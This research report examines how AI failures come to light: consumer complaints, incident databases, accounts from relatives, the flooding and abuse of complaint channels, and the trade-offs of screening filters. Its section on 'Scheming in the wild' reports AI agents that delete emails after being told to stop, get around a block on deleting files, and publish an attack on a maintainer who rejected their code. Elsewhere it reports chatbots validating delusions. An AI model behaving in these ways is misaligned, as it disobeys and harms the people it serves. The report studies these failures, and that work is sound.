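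This rate is almost useless as a measure of safety. A person whose relative has become delusional may not think of writing to a consumer protection agency. Some complaints also have little to do with how the model behaves. In those that FedScoop published, one person had lost money to a fake job reviewing hotels on a website that used OpenAI's name, and others were angry that the company had moved older models behind a more expensive subscription.

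No one can recover the true number by borrowing a complaint rate from another field. If 5 percent of people with serious psychological harm complained, as in Anderson's surveys of fraud, seven complaints would imply 140 cases. If one in 1,000 complained, a rate closer to that in Raval's enforcement cases, they would imply 7,000. The calculation also assumes that ChatGPT caused the harm in all seven cases. Gizmodo could not check the stories because the FTC had removed personal details before releasing the complaints.

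The complaints are more useful as leads. One came from a mother in Utah who said that ChatGPT was telling her delusional son not to take his medication and that his parents were dangerous. She had not contacted OpenAI because she couldn't find a phone number. Even without knowing how common such cases are, an investigator would have a specific behaviour to test and a reason to ask the company what it does with warnings from relatives.

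### Who fills the incident databases?

Journalists and researchers often cite public incident databases as evidence that AI failures are increasing. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, collects mainly news articles about alleged harms and near misses. Anyone can submit one, but few people do so regularly. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database by May 2024, and one of them had submitted 149 (23 percent). Anonymous contributors had submitted 15 percent of the total.

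The four were not reporting harm to themselves on anything like this scale. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) explain in *From Incidents to Insights* that the most active submitters are or were editors of the database, while most contributors have submitted a single report. According to Mengesha and colleagues, contributors usually read about an incident in the news and then send in the article. A failure therefore usually reaches the database only if a journalist covers it and a volunteer sees the story.

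This dependence on a few people makes trends hard to interpret. If the person with 149 incidents had been busy with something else, the database might have been almost a quarter smaller, even though AI systems would have failed just as often. Other volunteers might have filled some of the gap. A new, energetic editor could also make failures appear to increase sharply.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger database that uses software instead of volunteers to collect and classify news stories. However, the software treats articles published more than four days apart as possibly separate events, so one death can appear several times as a lawsuit over it proceeds. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for American cases of chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm and found 77 matches for 2025. Only three cases remained after they removed duplicates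 and general articles about the problem.

They also tried to estimate the total number of such failures by combining figures from OpenAI with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots. OpenAI reported that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also published figures on how often its models responded badly in difficult conversations of this kind.

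| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support over suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |

By these estimates, the number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, while the number of database entries rose sixfold. The share of conversations that went badly fell from 60 to about 33 percent, so chatbots were becoming safer per conversation even though the growth in database entries made them appear much worse.

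The estimates are rough. The researchers assumed that other companies' chatbots performed like ChatGPT and that their users behaved similarly. They also filled gaps in OpenAI's figures, which described some results only in relative terms. Most of the 4 million conversations presumably did not end in physical harm, so the figure is not a count of injuries missing from the database. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in their inputs, they found only a 59 percent probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.

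For most AI failures, even an estimate this rough is impossible. No company, for example, has published the share of applicants that its hiring tool wrongly rejects, and no one has surveyed a random sample of job seekers about it. Database entries can prove that a kind of failure has happened and, with duplicates removed, give a minimum number of cases, but they can't show how often it happens.

### What relatives see

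A person harmed by a chatbot may recognise the harm only after others do. The best evidence comes from the Human Line Project, a support group that collected accounts of harm to mental health through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 of these accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90.

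Clinicians read all 185 accounts and found clear descriptions of delusional beliefs in 102. In about half of those, the chatbot had validated the beliefs. The two groups of writers described quite different things.

| Described in the account | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
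| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

A person who has lost insight can no longer recognise a belief as a possible symptom of illness, so she is unlikely to report a chatbot for agreeing with her. Her family may notice the change within days, but they may never see the conversation. That would explain why relatives wrote more about isolation and users wrote more about what the chatbot had said.

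Other explanations are possible. The people whose relatives wrote in may have been more seriously ill, although both groups went to hospital at about the same rate. Relatives also filled in a different form, which asked directly whether the person had withdrawn from others. That question may explain some of the difference in isolation.

All four deaths by suicide in the collection were necessarily reported second-hand. By contrast, 12 of the 13 accounts about people under 18 were first-hand, perhaps because parents had not noticed the problem or did not know about the form. A complaint channel that accepted only first-hand reports would have missed nearly half of this collection, including every death, while one that accepted only relatives' reports would have missed almost all the accounts from minors and most descriptions of the chatbot's behaviour.

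Morrin and colleagues say the accounts can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. The people who wrote them had chosen to contact a support group for people who believe AI harmed them, and nobody checked their stories against medical records. More than two-thirds of the cases were in North America. ChatGPT was involved in 68 percent of cases, but that may only reflect its popularity.

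The dates are similarly ambiguous. Among the 86 accounts that said when the harm began, most placed it between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made one of its models excessively sycophantic, which could have led to more delusions. But chatbot use was also growing, and people filling in the form, which opened in August, would have found recent events easiest to remember and describe. OpenAI could investigate by comparing conversations from before and after the update, which no support group can do.

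### Counting failures without waiting for reports

Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data for harms that are too private or diffuse for people to report. A developer could ask trained reviewers to read a random sample of conversations, with protections for users' privacy. If they read 10,000 and found 20 failures, the true rate would probably be between 0.12 and 0.31 percent. The developer could multiply that rate by the total number of conversations to estimate all failures, then compare the estimate with the complaints received to see how many people don't report them.

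Using software to find the failures would be cheaper, but it can greatly overestimate their rate when they are rare. Suppose the true rate is 0.01 percent, or one conversation in 10,000, and the software wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless conversations. It will flag about ten harmless conversations for each real failure, and the estimate will be roughly ten times too high. Someone has to check the flagged conversations and a sample of those the software passed.

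For hiring tools, a city could instead inspect employers at random. Suppose New York's hiring law covered 5,000 employers and inspectors found breaches at 30 of 100 randomly chosen ones. About 1,500 employers would be breaking the law, give or take 450. If the two complaints the city received were about two different offenders, about one offender in 750 would have drawn a complaint. The city's consumer department could have produced a real estimate, but it declined the state auditors' recommendation to look for breaches without waiting for complaints.

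## How often are complaint channels flooded or abused, and what do filters cost?

Nobody has measured how often people abuse the channels for complaining about AI systems. Some of these channels, such as New York City's for hiring software, have received too few complaints for abuse to be a problem. Older channels for complaints about airport noise, credit reports and copyright have had serious problems with flooding or abuse, and chatbots have since made complaints much easier to write. Filters can reduce the load, but most also turn away people with real grievances.

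Officials use "abuse" for four different problems: constant complaints from one person, mass-produced complaints, complaints meant to hurt a rival or silence a critic, and sincere complaints that turn out to be wrong. A filter that stops one may do nothing about the others.

### One person, many complaints

In 2015, the residents of one house in Washington, DC, made 6,852 of the 8,760 noise complaints that Reagan National Airport received, or 78 percent. *Airport Noise NIMBYism* (Dourado and Russell, 2016) calculated that they complained almost 19 times a day. At Denver's airport, one person who lived 30 miles away made 73 percent of the complaints, and four callers made 96 percent. San Francisco's airport recorded 890,376 complaints from 9,561 callers.

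Denver's 4,870 complaints about aircraft came from 42 households. An official who looked only at the total would badly misjudge how many people the aircraft disturbed. Counting complainants as well as complaints would prevent this mistake.

Dourado and Russell worry that these callers have pushed federal regulators to set overly strict noise limits. They have much weaker evidence for this because they had no data on complaints to the regulator itself. Frequent complaints may also be accurate. Nineteen loud planes may well have passed over the house in Washington every day, and the neighbours may have disliked them just as much without complaining.

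A man whom court papers call F R sent Austria's data protection authority 77 similar complaints about various companies in around 20 months, and regularly telephoned to add more. In April 2020 the authority refused to act on one of the complaints, about a company that he said had not answered his request for his personal data. The GDPR lets an authority refuse "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests or charge a fee for them, and the authority considered 77 excessive.

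In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a data protection authority cannot refuse complaints because of their number alone. It must show that the complainant had an abusive intention. If 77 companies ignore a person's requests, he has grounds for 77 complaints, and a numerical limit would mainly protect the companies. The authority also couldn't argue that F R's complaints took up time it needed for other people, because member states must give authorities enough staff to handle the complaints they receive.

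The CJEU said abuse might involve a person complaining about many companies with which he has no real connection, in terms suggesting that he wants to paralyse the authority. The Austrian courts had to decide whether F R fitted this description. An authority that proves abuse can charge a fee or refuse to act on the complaint, but it must give reasons for its choice.

In March 2026 the court applied the principle from F R's case to requests for data that people send to companies, according to Greenberg Traurig. DLA Piper (2026) says a company can refuse even a person's first request if they made it only to create grounds for claiming compensation. Abuse therefore depends on intent, so even 77 complaints can be legitimate. This seems fair, but intent is hard to prove, and an official might spend longer investigating F R's motives than answering his complaint.

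The AI Act has no such test and has less need of one, because an authority that only has to take complaints "into account" can set aside the 77th complaint without proving anything about the person who sent it. A flood of complaints can cause more damage when the law obliges a regulator to do more for each complainant.

### Templates and copies

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes many complainants' descriptions of their problems. A fraud blogger used AI to compare 3.8 million of these descriptions, dating from March 2015 to July 2026. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* reports that 43 percent came from templates and that 1.7 million were exact copies of at least one other complaint. The blogger blames "credit washers", who dispute debts they owe, hoping to get them off their credit reports.

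But copied wording does not make a complaint false. A woman whose credit report contains a stranger's debt might download the same letter as a man trying to escape a debt he really owes. The 43 percent measures how many people use templates, and the share who are lying could be much lower.

Mass-produced submissions can also come from invented people. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them. These were comments on a proposal, not complaints about a company, but they show that one person with a simple program could flood a public channel before chatbots existed.

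The fake comments were easier for investigators to spot because they followed a standard pattern and only swapped synonyms. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) warned that comments written by a language model would be harder to recognise as coordinated. A program can now give each invented complainant a different story and style.

### Rivals and critics

The best evidence on malicious complaints comes from copyright. In the United States, an online service that promptly removes material after a copyright notice is largely protected from liability, so it has a strong incentive to remove the material before checking the complaint. Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter (2006) studied notices that asked Google to remove links from its search results, and found that 57 percent came from businesses targeting apparent competitors. Some of those competitors had probably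 copied the material, so 57 percent is an upper limit on the share of notices that businesses misused against competitors.

Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield (2016) later examined a sample from more than 108 million removal requests sent over six months, most of them generated by software. About 4 percent targeted material that clearly wasn't the copyrighted work. If that rate held for all the requests, more than 4 million were mistaken. Counting requests that raised other doubts, about 28 percent were questionable. Sloppy automation probably caused more of these errors than malice did.

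People also use false reports to silence critics. In December 2021, Meta removed a network in Vietnam whose members had sent hundreds, sometimes thousands, of false reports about individual activists and other government critics to try to get those critics' Facebook accounts deleted.

These tactics work because a platform may act on a report before anyone has checked it. A complaint under the AI Act does not take a product off the market, so a vendor that lied about a rival's hiring tool would gain less. The rival might still have to pay legal fees and might lose a nervous customer. Legislators can limit this kind of abuse, with very little harm to sincere complainants, by attaching no automatic penalty to a complaint.

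### Honest mistakes and curl's bug reports

Sincere errors may be the largest of the four problems. The clearest figures come from curl, a free program that many other programs use to transfer data. Between 2019 and July 2025, the project paid outsiders more than $90,000 for reporting 81 genuine vulnerabilities.

By then, "AI slop" (plausible but worthless text from a chatbot) made up about 20 percent of that year's submissions. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that only about 5 percent had proved to be vulnerabilities. About three-quarters were neither. Stenberg suspected that AI was used in many of those too, but a good number presumably came from people who believed they had found a vulnerability.

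The project ended its bug bounty on February 1, 2026. In March it resumed collecting reports through HackerOne, the bug-reporting company. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the slop had stopped being a problem. Nearly every report now involved AI, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16 percent, at or slightly above its level before the slop began.

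| | First half of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a week | About 2 | About 4 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | 5% | 15–16% |
| Genuine vulnerabilities, at a yearly rate | About 5 | About 32 |
| Other reports, at a yearly rate | About 99 | About 176 |

Better AI models probably explain most of the improvement. Removing the money may also have helped by driving away people who were guessing, but the maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend, and not all of them had dropped a bounty that February.

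The curl maintainers are still overloaded. Since October 26, they have asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders can help assess them. In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five, classed another 36 as ordinary bugs, and found only one completely wrong. Although most of the reports were useful, the small team struggled to keep up with them.

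Regulators can't expect quality to recover in the same way. A curl maintainer can check a report by running a short script to see whether the program fails, but an official can't check a complaint about a hiring tool until the vendor hands over its data.

### AI-written complaints to public bodies

Complaints to several authorities have risen sharply since chatbots became common, though AI is seldom the only explanation. Tennessee's Division of Consumer Affairs received 9,938 complaints in 2025, 16 percent more than the year before. Citizen Portal's *Attorney General's Division of Consumer Affairs reports spike in complaints* (2026) says the division's director, Claire Marcellus, attributed part of the rise to shutdowns at federal regulators, which sent consumers to the states instead. She also said more and more people were telling her office that ChatGPT had advised them to complain.

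In Britain, complaints to The Property Ombudsman, which handles disputes with property businesses, were more than 50 percent higher in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2024. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) lists AI tools among the causes, along with housing reform and greater awareness of consumers' rights. Complaints to the separate Housing Ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

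The rise in complaints to the Housing Ombudsman may have another cause. Until October 2022, tenants had to take a complaint through a politician or tenant panel, or wait eight weeks, before the ombudsman would consider it. Parliament abolished this filter shortly before ChatGPT was released. The extra complaints do not seem to have been weaker than earlier ones. The ombudsman found maladministration in 55 percent of its decisions in 2022–23 and in more than 70 percent two years later. Those figures cover only the cases it accepted for investigation, but a flood of unfounded complaints would more likely have lowered them.

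Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for similar surges in 12 countries. They counted only cases that officials or a credible outside source blamed on AI, and found 84, ten of which concerned regulatory complaints. In most cases people were acting in good faith, but a few involved organised campaigns, such as mass challenges to voters' registrations.

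The study can't establish that AI caused the surges, because only 25 of the cases had figures over time and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release. Schmitz and colleagues classed 60 percent of the cases as increases in number and 90 percent as increases in complexity, with half showing both. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. British local government lawyers say complaints that once filled two pages are now often ten times longer, according to BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*, which summarises a Guardian report.

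Length matters even if the number of complaints stays the same. Suppose an official needs five minutes to read a two-page complaint. Reading ten thousand of them would take about 833 hours, or half a year's work for one person. If each complaint were ten times longer and took ten times as long to read, the work would take five people a year. A length limit would avoid most of the extra work, and it would deter few people as long as they could send documents later.

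### Why a good screen passes mostly empty complaints

Suppose an authority receives 10,000 complaints, of which 100 reveal a real failure. It buys a screening tool that correctly classifies 90 percent of the complaints that reveal a failure and 90 percent of those that don't.

| | Real failures | Empty complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Passed by the screen | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
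| Rejected by the screen | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |

Eleven out of every 12 complaints that pass are still empty, because empty complaints far outnumber real ones and the tool wrongly passes 10 percent of them. The screen still helps. If the authority can investigate 50 complaints a year, it will find about four real failures a year by choosing from those that passed, compared with one every two years by choosing at random from all complaints.

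If a flood adds another 10,000 empty complaints, the screen will pass 1,990 empty ones along with the same 90 real ones, and the 50 investigations will find about two failures instead of four. The authority would then gain more from rejecting more of the empty complaints than from catching the last few real ones. With the original 10,000 complaints, a tool that rejected 99 percent of the empty ones would pass only 99 of them, so nearly half of the complaints it passed would be real.

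The average also doesn't show whose complaints are rejected. Suppose 80 of the 100 real complaints come from confident writers and 20 from people who write little English. A tool that passes 78 of the first group and 12 of the second still passes 90 percent of the real complaints, but it rejects 40 percent of those from the second group. New York's heating complaints suggest that people who write little English are already less likely to complain.

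### What filters stop and whom they deter

| Filter | What it stops | Whom it deters or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Required reasons | Vague or one-line complaints | People who can't see how the system works |
| Identity checks | Invented complainants | Employees, and others who fear exposure |
| Fees | Casual and mass complaints | Poorer people, and anyone with little to gain |
| Suspension of repeat abusers | Persistent false complaints | A suspended person's next sound complaint |
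| Priority for trusted flaggers | Long waits for reliable reports | Everyone further back in the queue |
| Grouping of duplicates | Repeated work on one fault | Separate victims whose complaints look alike |
| Automated triage | Obvious mistakes and wrong addresses | Unusual or badly written complaints |

Complainants who had to give reasons once had to make some effort, which helped screen out empty complaints. A chatbot can now write those reasons in seconds, so the requirement stops fewer empty complaints, though it also deters fewer people who find official forms difficult. Evidence that an official can check, such as a rejection email or a prompt that reproduces a fault, is still a useful test. But requiring it from everyone would exclude people who can't provide it, such as a job applicant who never saw her score.

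Fees are the filter that has been evaluated most clearly, in British employment tribunals. From July 2013, people had to pay up to £1,200 to take a claim against an employer to a full hearing, partly because the government wanted to discourage weak claims. Claims fell by about two-thirds and did not recover. The UK Supreme Court, which struck the fees down in 2017, found that a smaller share of claims succeeded after the fees were introduced. That share should have risen if the fees had mainly deterred weak claims.

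A fee would probably deter complaints about AI even more than tribunal claims. A worker who won at a tribunal could receive thousands of pounds, but someone who reports a hiring tool to a regulator usually gets nothing, so even £10 might put her off. The same fee would hardly deter a vendor trying to harm a competitor. The GDPR avoids most of this problem by allowing a fee only for unfounded or excessive complaints, but the authority must prove that a complaint is one or the other.

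Identity checks would have kept most of the invented people out of the FCC's files. They can also help limit how many complaints each person sends, which is one reason Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity for the most exposed services. But an employee may not want her name in a file about her employer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reduce this problem. An outside body checks the person's identity, and the recipient learns only that a real person is behind the AI agent that sent the message. A complaint system could work similarly if complainants trusted the body that knew their names.

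Under Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform must warn a person who frequently sends "manifestly unfounded" reports of illegal content, and then stop processing that person's reports for a reasonable time. The platform has to consider how many reports were unfounded, what share of the total they made up, how serious the misuse was and, if possible, what the person intended. These rules don't apply to complaints under the AI Act, but a regulator could copy them.

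Judging reporters by the share of their reports that are sound protects people who report often and accurately. Someone with 60 sound reports out of 77 should be safe from suspension, while someone with two out of 77 may not be. Suspension does little against a person who can open a new account, so it works best with identity checks. Platforms must publish how many people they suspend, but those counts don't show how many deserved it.

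Article 22 covers trusted flaggers, organisations whose reports platforms must handle first. A national regulator grants the status to organisations that have relevant expertise, are independent of the platforms, and work accurately and objectively. It can withdraw the status if an organisation's reports are poor.

YouTube has run a trusted flagger programme since 2012. In 2016 the company said that trusted flaggers' reports were accurate more than 90 percent of the time, three times the rate for an average user. YouTube judged the accuracy itself and had chosen people with good records, so trusted flagger status probably didn't cause the whole difference. A similar gap appeared in its copyright system. In the first half of 2021, YouTube found that abusive requests accounted for more than 8 percent of the videos people asked it to remove through its public form, a rate more than 30 times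 higher than in the tools it restricts to selected users.

These figures are a good reason to read trusted reports first, but not to read only those. If an authority can investigate 50 complaints a year and trusted groups supply 45 plausible ones, everyone else competes for five places. Trusted groups are also likely to miss problems outside their fields. An authority could reserve a fixed share of its investigations for complaints from people with no special status.

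Grouping duplicates burdens complainants less, provided that the authority keeps the count. Fifty reports of the same fault need only one investigation, but the count is a sign of how many people the fault affects. The authority should group reports by the alleged fault rather than the wording, because AI can describe the same fault in many ways, and people with separate problems can send identical template letters. Stenberg has noticed that curl now gets very detailed duplicates, presumably because different people point similar AI tools at the same code.

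In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, officials responded to the surge by introducing AI tools, usually for a single step such as analysing public comments or detecting fake medical certificates. In 14 cases they added obstacles. Japanese authorities, for example, blocked submissions from certain internet addresses. The study did not measure whether any of these responses worked or whom they turned away.

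An authority could test its screening tool by having staff read a random sample of the rejected complaints. The sample must be large because real failures are rare. In the example above, the tool rejected 8,920 complaints, including ten about real failures. A sample of 500 would have only about a 44 percent chance of including one of those ten, so finding none would be weak evidence that the tool was safe. Staff could learn more by adding complaints from past cases that revealed real failures to the incoming ones, including some from people who write little English, and checking how many the tool rejected.

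## Which failures does each kind of trigger find?

Complaints mostly reveal failures that people can recognise in their own case. Researchers and officials are more likely to find failures that show up only across many cases or in a company's own records.

### Expected reports

The filters between a failure and a report come down to two shares in a simple formula:

expected reports = people affected × share who recognise the failure × share of those who report it

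The table applies it to two failures. The inputs are illustrative, although the 5 percent is borrowed from Anderson's fraud surveys.

| | Biased hiring tool | Shocking chatbot reply |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share who recognise the failure | 0.1% | 90% |
| Share of those who report it | 5% | 5% |
| Expected reports | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Chance of at least one report | 39% | 99% |
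| Chance of at least three reports | 1% | 83% |

The hiring tool affects 100 times as many people as the shocking chatbot reply but produces one-ninth as many reports. An authority might wait for three reports before investigating, because a single complaint is often mistaken. It would then investigate most shocking chatbot replies, but almost never a tool like this one. If the tool affected another 10,000 applicants every year and the authority kept every complaint, the third complaint would arrive after six years on average.

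Encouraging people to report would help only a little. If twice as many of the applicants who recognised the bias reported it, the chance of three reports would rise from 1 to 8 percent. If better information let 1 percent of applicants recognise the bias instead of 0.1 percent, the chance would rise to 88 percent. A notice that only mentions software might not achieve this, since an applicant can know that a tool scored her without knowing that it favours younger people.

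The last two rows of the table assume that people report independently, but often they don't. Suppose nobody reports the hiring tool unless a newspaper covers it, and that coverage has a one in ten chance of happening and would bring in five reports on average. The expected number of reports is still 0.5, but the chance of at least one falls from 39 to 10 percent, while the chance of at least three rises from 1 to 9 percent. Three complaints to an authority in one week may therefore result from a single article rather than three separate discoveries.

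### Who investigated and who sued

Records of real incidents offer a rough check on the formula. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied what people and organisations did after 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection that volunteers compile mainly from news reports. The researchers developed their categories by reading 200 incidents, then used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to code the whole collection. In a check against human coders, the model correctly coded 87 percent of the actions and 79 percent of the groups responsible for them.

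The study found investigations in 357 incidents and legal action in 176. Some incidents involved more than one group. The approximate figures below come from the study's percentages.

| Group | Led an investigation | Began legal action |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators and government bodies | 220 | 23 |
| Media | 77 | About 5 |
| AI companies | 72 | About 10 |
| Advocacy groups | About 11 | 44 |
| Academics | About 6 | 0 |
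| Affected users | About 1 | 84 |
| Affected people who were not users | 0 | 27 |

Small differences, such as the one between the media and AI companies, are meaningless because of the coding errors. Public bodies' lead in investigations is probably too large for coding errors to explain.

As the formula suggests, many of the people who sued could point to a harm. They included Megan Garcia, the mother in the Character.AI case, and religious authors who said that Meta and Microsoft had produced AI content from their copyrighted works. Users began legal action three times as often as affected non-users, a group that would presumably include an applicant scored by an employer's software. This may be because non-users are less likely to notice what happened to them, or simply because the repository contains more incidents that harmed users.

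The 220 investigations led by public bodies are weaker evidence about triggers, because the study recorded who led each investigation, not who prompted it. In South Korea, for example, the journalist Ko Narin exposed deepfake pornography in schools, which caused a public outcry and eventually a government investigation of the messaging service Telegram. A count by leader would attribute that investigation only to the government. The count of about six investigations led by academics may similarly understate how often research leads others to act.

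Journalists can expose a failure without getting anyone to fix it. ProPublica reported on an analytics system that the consulting firm McKinsey had provided to measure violence at New York's Rikers Island jail, and the system stayed in use. Xiao and colleagues conclude that legal cases brought by regulators are far more likely to have concrete consequences than those brought by private parties. Regulators have stronger powers, but they can also choose cases they expect to win, and many of the private lawsuits were unfinished when the study ended.

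### Slow harm to children

The formula would predict few reports of harm that builds up gradually, since the person may never recognise it. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's news monitor. Two researchers coded the incidents independently, then settled their disagreements. They gave each incident at most one code for the harm to the individual child.

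Sexualisation was the most common specific harm, with 316 incidents, followed by sexual exploitation with 131. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79 and self-harm for 69. The researchers had also prepared a code for desensitisation, but no incidents received it.

These numbers are not a ranking of the dangers to children. Jiao and colleagues warn that public reports are biased towards sudden, shocking events and away from harms such as emotional dependence and subtle persuasion, which develop in private and rarely produce an event to report. They describe a companion chatbot that follows the rules in every reply but makes a child dependent on it over several weeks. A parent who read any one of those conversations might find nothing to complain about.

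Even when slow harm enters the records, it can look like a sudden event. The researchers classified harm by its outcome, so they coded the death of Garcia's son as loss of life. The months of growing attachment appear only in a separate code for what went wrong with the system, so a count of harms alone would leave them out.

By contrast, a failure at a school near Baltimore in 2025 was immediately obvious to the student it affected and to everyone watching. The school's weapons-detection software flagged his bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed him.

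A harm can also be obvious to someone who has no relationship with the company. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes. The girls had never used the app, so a complaint form open only to account holders would not have helped them.

The study did not record who first reported each incident, so it can't show whether parents, journalists or officials found different kinds of harm. By the usual standard for such work, the coders agreed on types of harm only well enough to support tentative conclusions. The researchers' warning about slow harm is partly an inference from how reporting works, because public reports can't show how much dependence went unreported.

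### What technically skilled users notice

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, often fail in ways their users can easily see. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for evidence of AI systems that ignored instructions or deceived people. They looked for posts with screenshots or links to conversations between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026.

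Their search terms matched about 3.4 million posts. One language model kept 183,420 of them for closer analysis. A more capable model then scored the evidence in each post from 0 to 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. It gave 895 posts a score of at least 5. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents. In a test on 52 posts, this model's scores matched the two human reviewers' joint scores slightly better than the reviewers' individual scores had matched each other.

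In one incident, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, an agent that could not delete files by the usual method found another way. In the highest-scoring incident, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular charting tool, rejected code an agent had submitted, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. He recognised what had happened and wrote about it publicly.

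These people had evidence that a rejected job applicant lacks. They knew what they had told the agent to do, could see what it did instead, and could take a screenshot. But a post on X does not oblige anyone to respond, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the incidents were in the AI Incident Database. Many users therefore recognised a failure and reported it publicly without triggering any known scrutiny.

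The 698 incidents in the collection are far from a random sample. Users of X are disproportionately technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, so the collection probably contains too many coding agents and too few systems used in schools, hospitals or government. Employees may be unable to share what happened at work. People are more likely to post about dramatic behaviour, and some screenshots may be fake. Most of the incidents (516) received the lowest qualifying score, and some may have been ordinary software mistakes rather than deception or disobedience.

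The researchers also don't know how many times people used agents without trouble, so they can't calculate a failure rate. Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7. That could mean agents were behaving worse, people were using them more, or people were posting better evidence.

Later figures show that such trends need careful interpretation. The same research centre now runs a monitoring project, the Loss of Control Observatory, which found more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). But July's total seems to have been close to the 319 incidents in the month to mid-March, so either the number fell in between or the project changed how it counted.

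The OECD's news monitor also recorded the July figures. Its entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), covers all 300 or so cases together, so a researcher counting the monitor's entries would count them as one.

### What incident records leave out

News reports, lawsuits and public posts describe failures that somebody noticed, so they can't show what every trigger missed. This omission can badly distort any comparison. Suppose there are 500 visible failures and 500 hidden ones, and journalists report 90 percent of the visible ones and 1 percent of the hidden ones. A database built from their articles would contain 450 visible failures and 5 hidden ones. Visible failures would make up about 99 percent of the database but only half of all failures.

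Real databases favour some cases in much the same way. Mengesha and colleagues expect them to include sudden, dramatic harm to an outspoken English-speaking victim with money and connections, especially if AI was clearly responsible. They think algorithmic bias that reaches the courts has only a moderate chance of being included. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, has a related problem. Its largest group of sources comes from one independent research site, and companies that disclose more failures appear more often.

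Some responses to failures are also easier to see than others. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,705 entries from three incident repositories, using one news article for each entry. Among the entries where a response could be classified, between 34 and 45 percent included legal or regulatory action, depending on the repository. But Popchanovska and colleagues point out that journalists tend to report lawsuits and fines, while repairs often stay in a company's internal records. If a researcher's private flaw report leads an engineer to fix a fault, the repositories probably won't record it, so they are likely to understate what researchers and employees achieve.

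*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests measuring the uncertainty with a method from the economist Charles Manski, which calculates the range of answers that the missing cases would allow. Suppose 70 percent of recorded failures are visible harms to individuals. If half of all failures are missing from the records, the true share could be anywhere from 35 to 85 percent. If nine-tenths are missing, it could be anywhere from 7 to 97 percent, so the records give almost no information about what is typical.

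Comparing two lists of failures can help estimate the total number if different people compiled the lists by different means. Suppose researchers have found 100 failures and regulators have found 50, with 5 on both lists. The researchers found one-tenth of the failures on the regulators' list, so if the lists are independent, they probably found about one-tenth of all failures, which implies a total of about 1,000. This estimate covers only failures that both groups had some chance of finding, so it omits a flaw that never leaves a developer's offices and that no regulator asks about.

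### Matching failures to triggers

The table below compares the five groups across five types of failure. "Documented" means the group's action has led someone to examine a real or alleged failure of that type at least once. "Plausible" means the group could obtain useful evidence, but there is no clear example yet. "Unsupported" means there is no clear example and the group normally can't see the evidence.

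| Type of failure | Affected individuals | Users and the public | Outside researchers | Agencies | Attorneys general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm to an individual | Documented: Character.AI | Documented: deepfakes in South Korea | Plausible | Documented: ChatGPT in Italy | Documented: Character.AI |
| Statistical discrimination | Documented: Workday | Plausible | Documented: Optum | Documented: Apple Card | Documented: Earnest |
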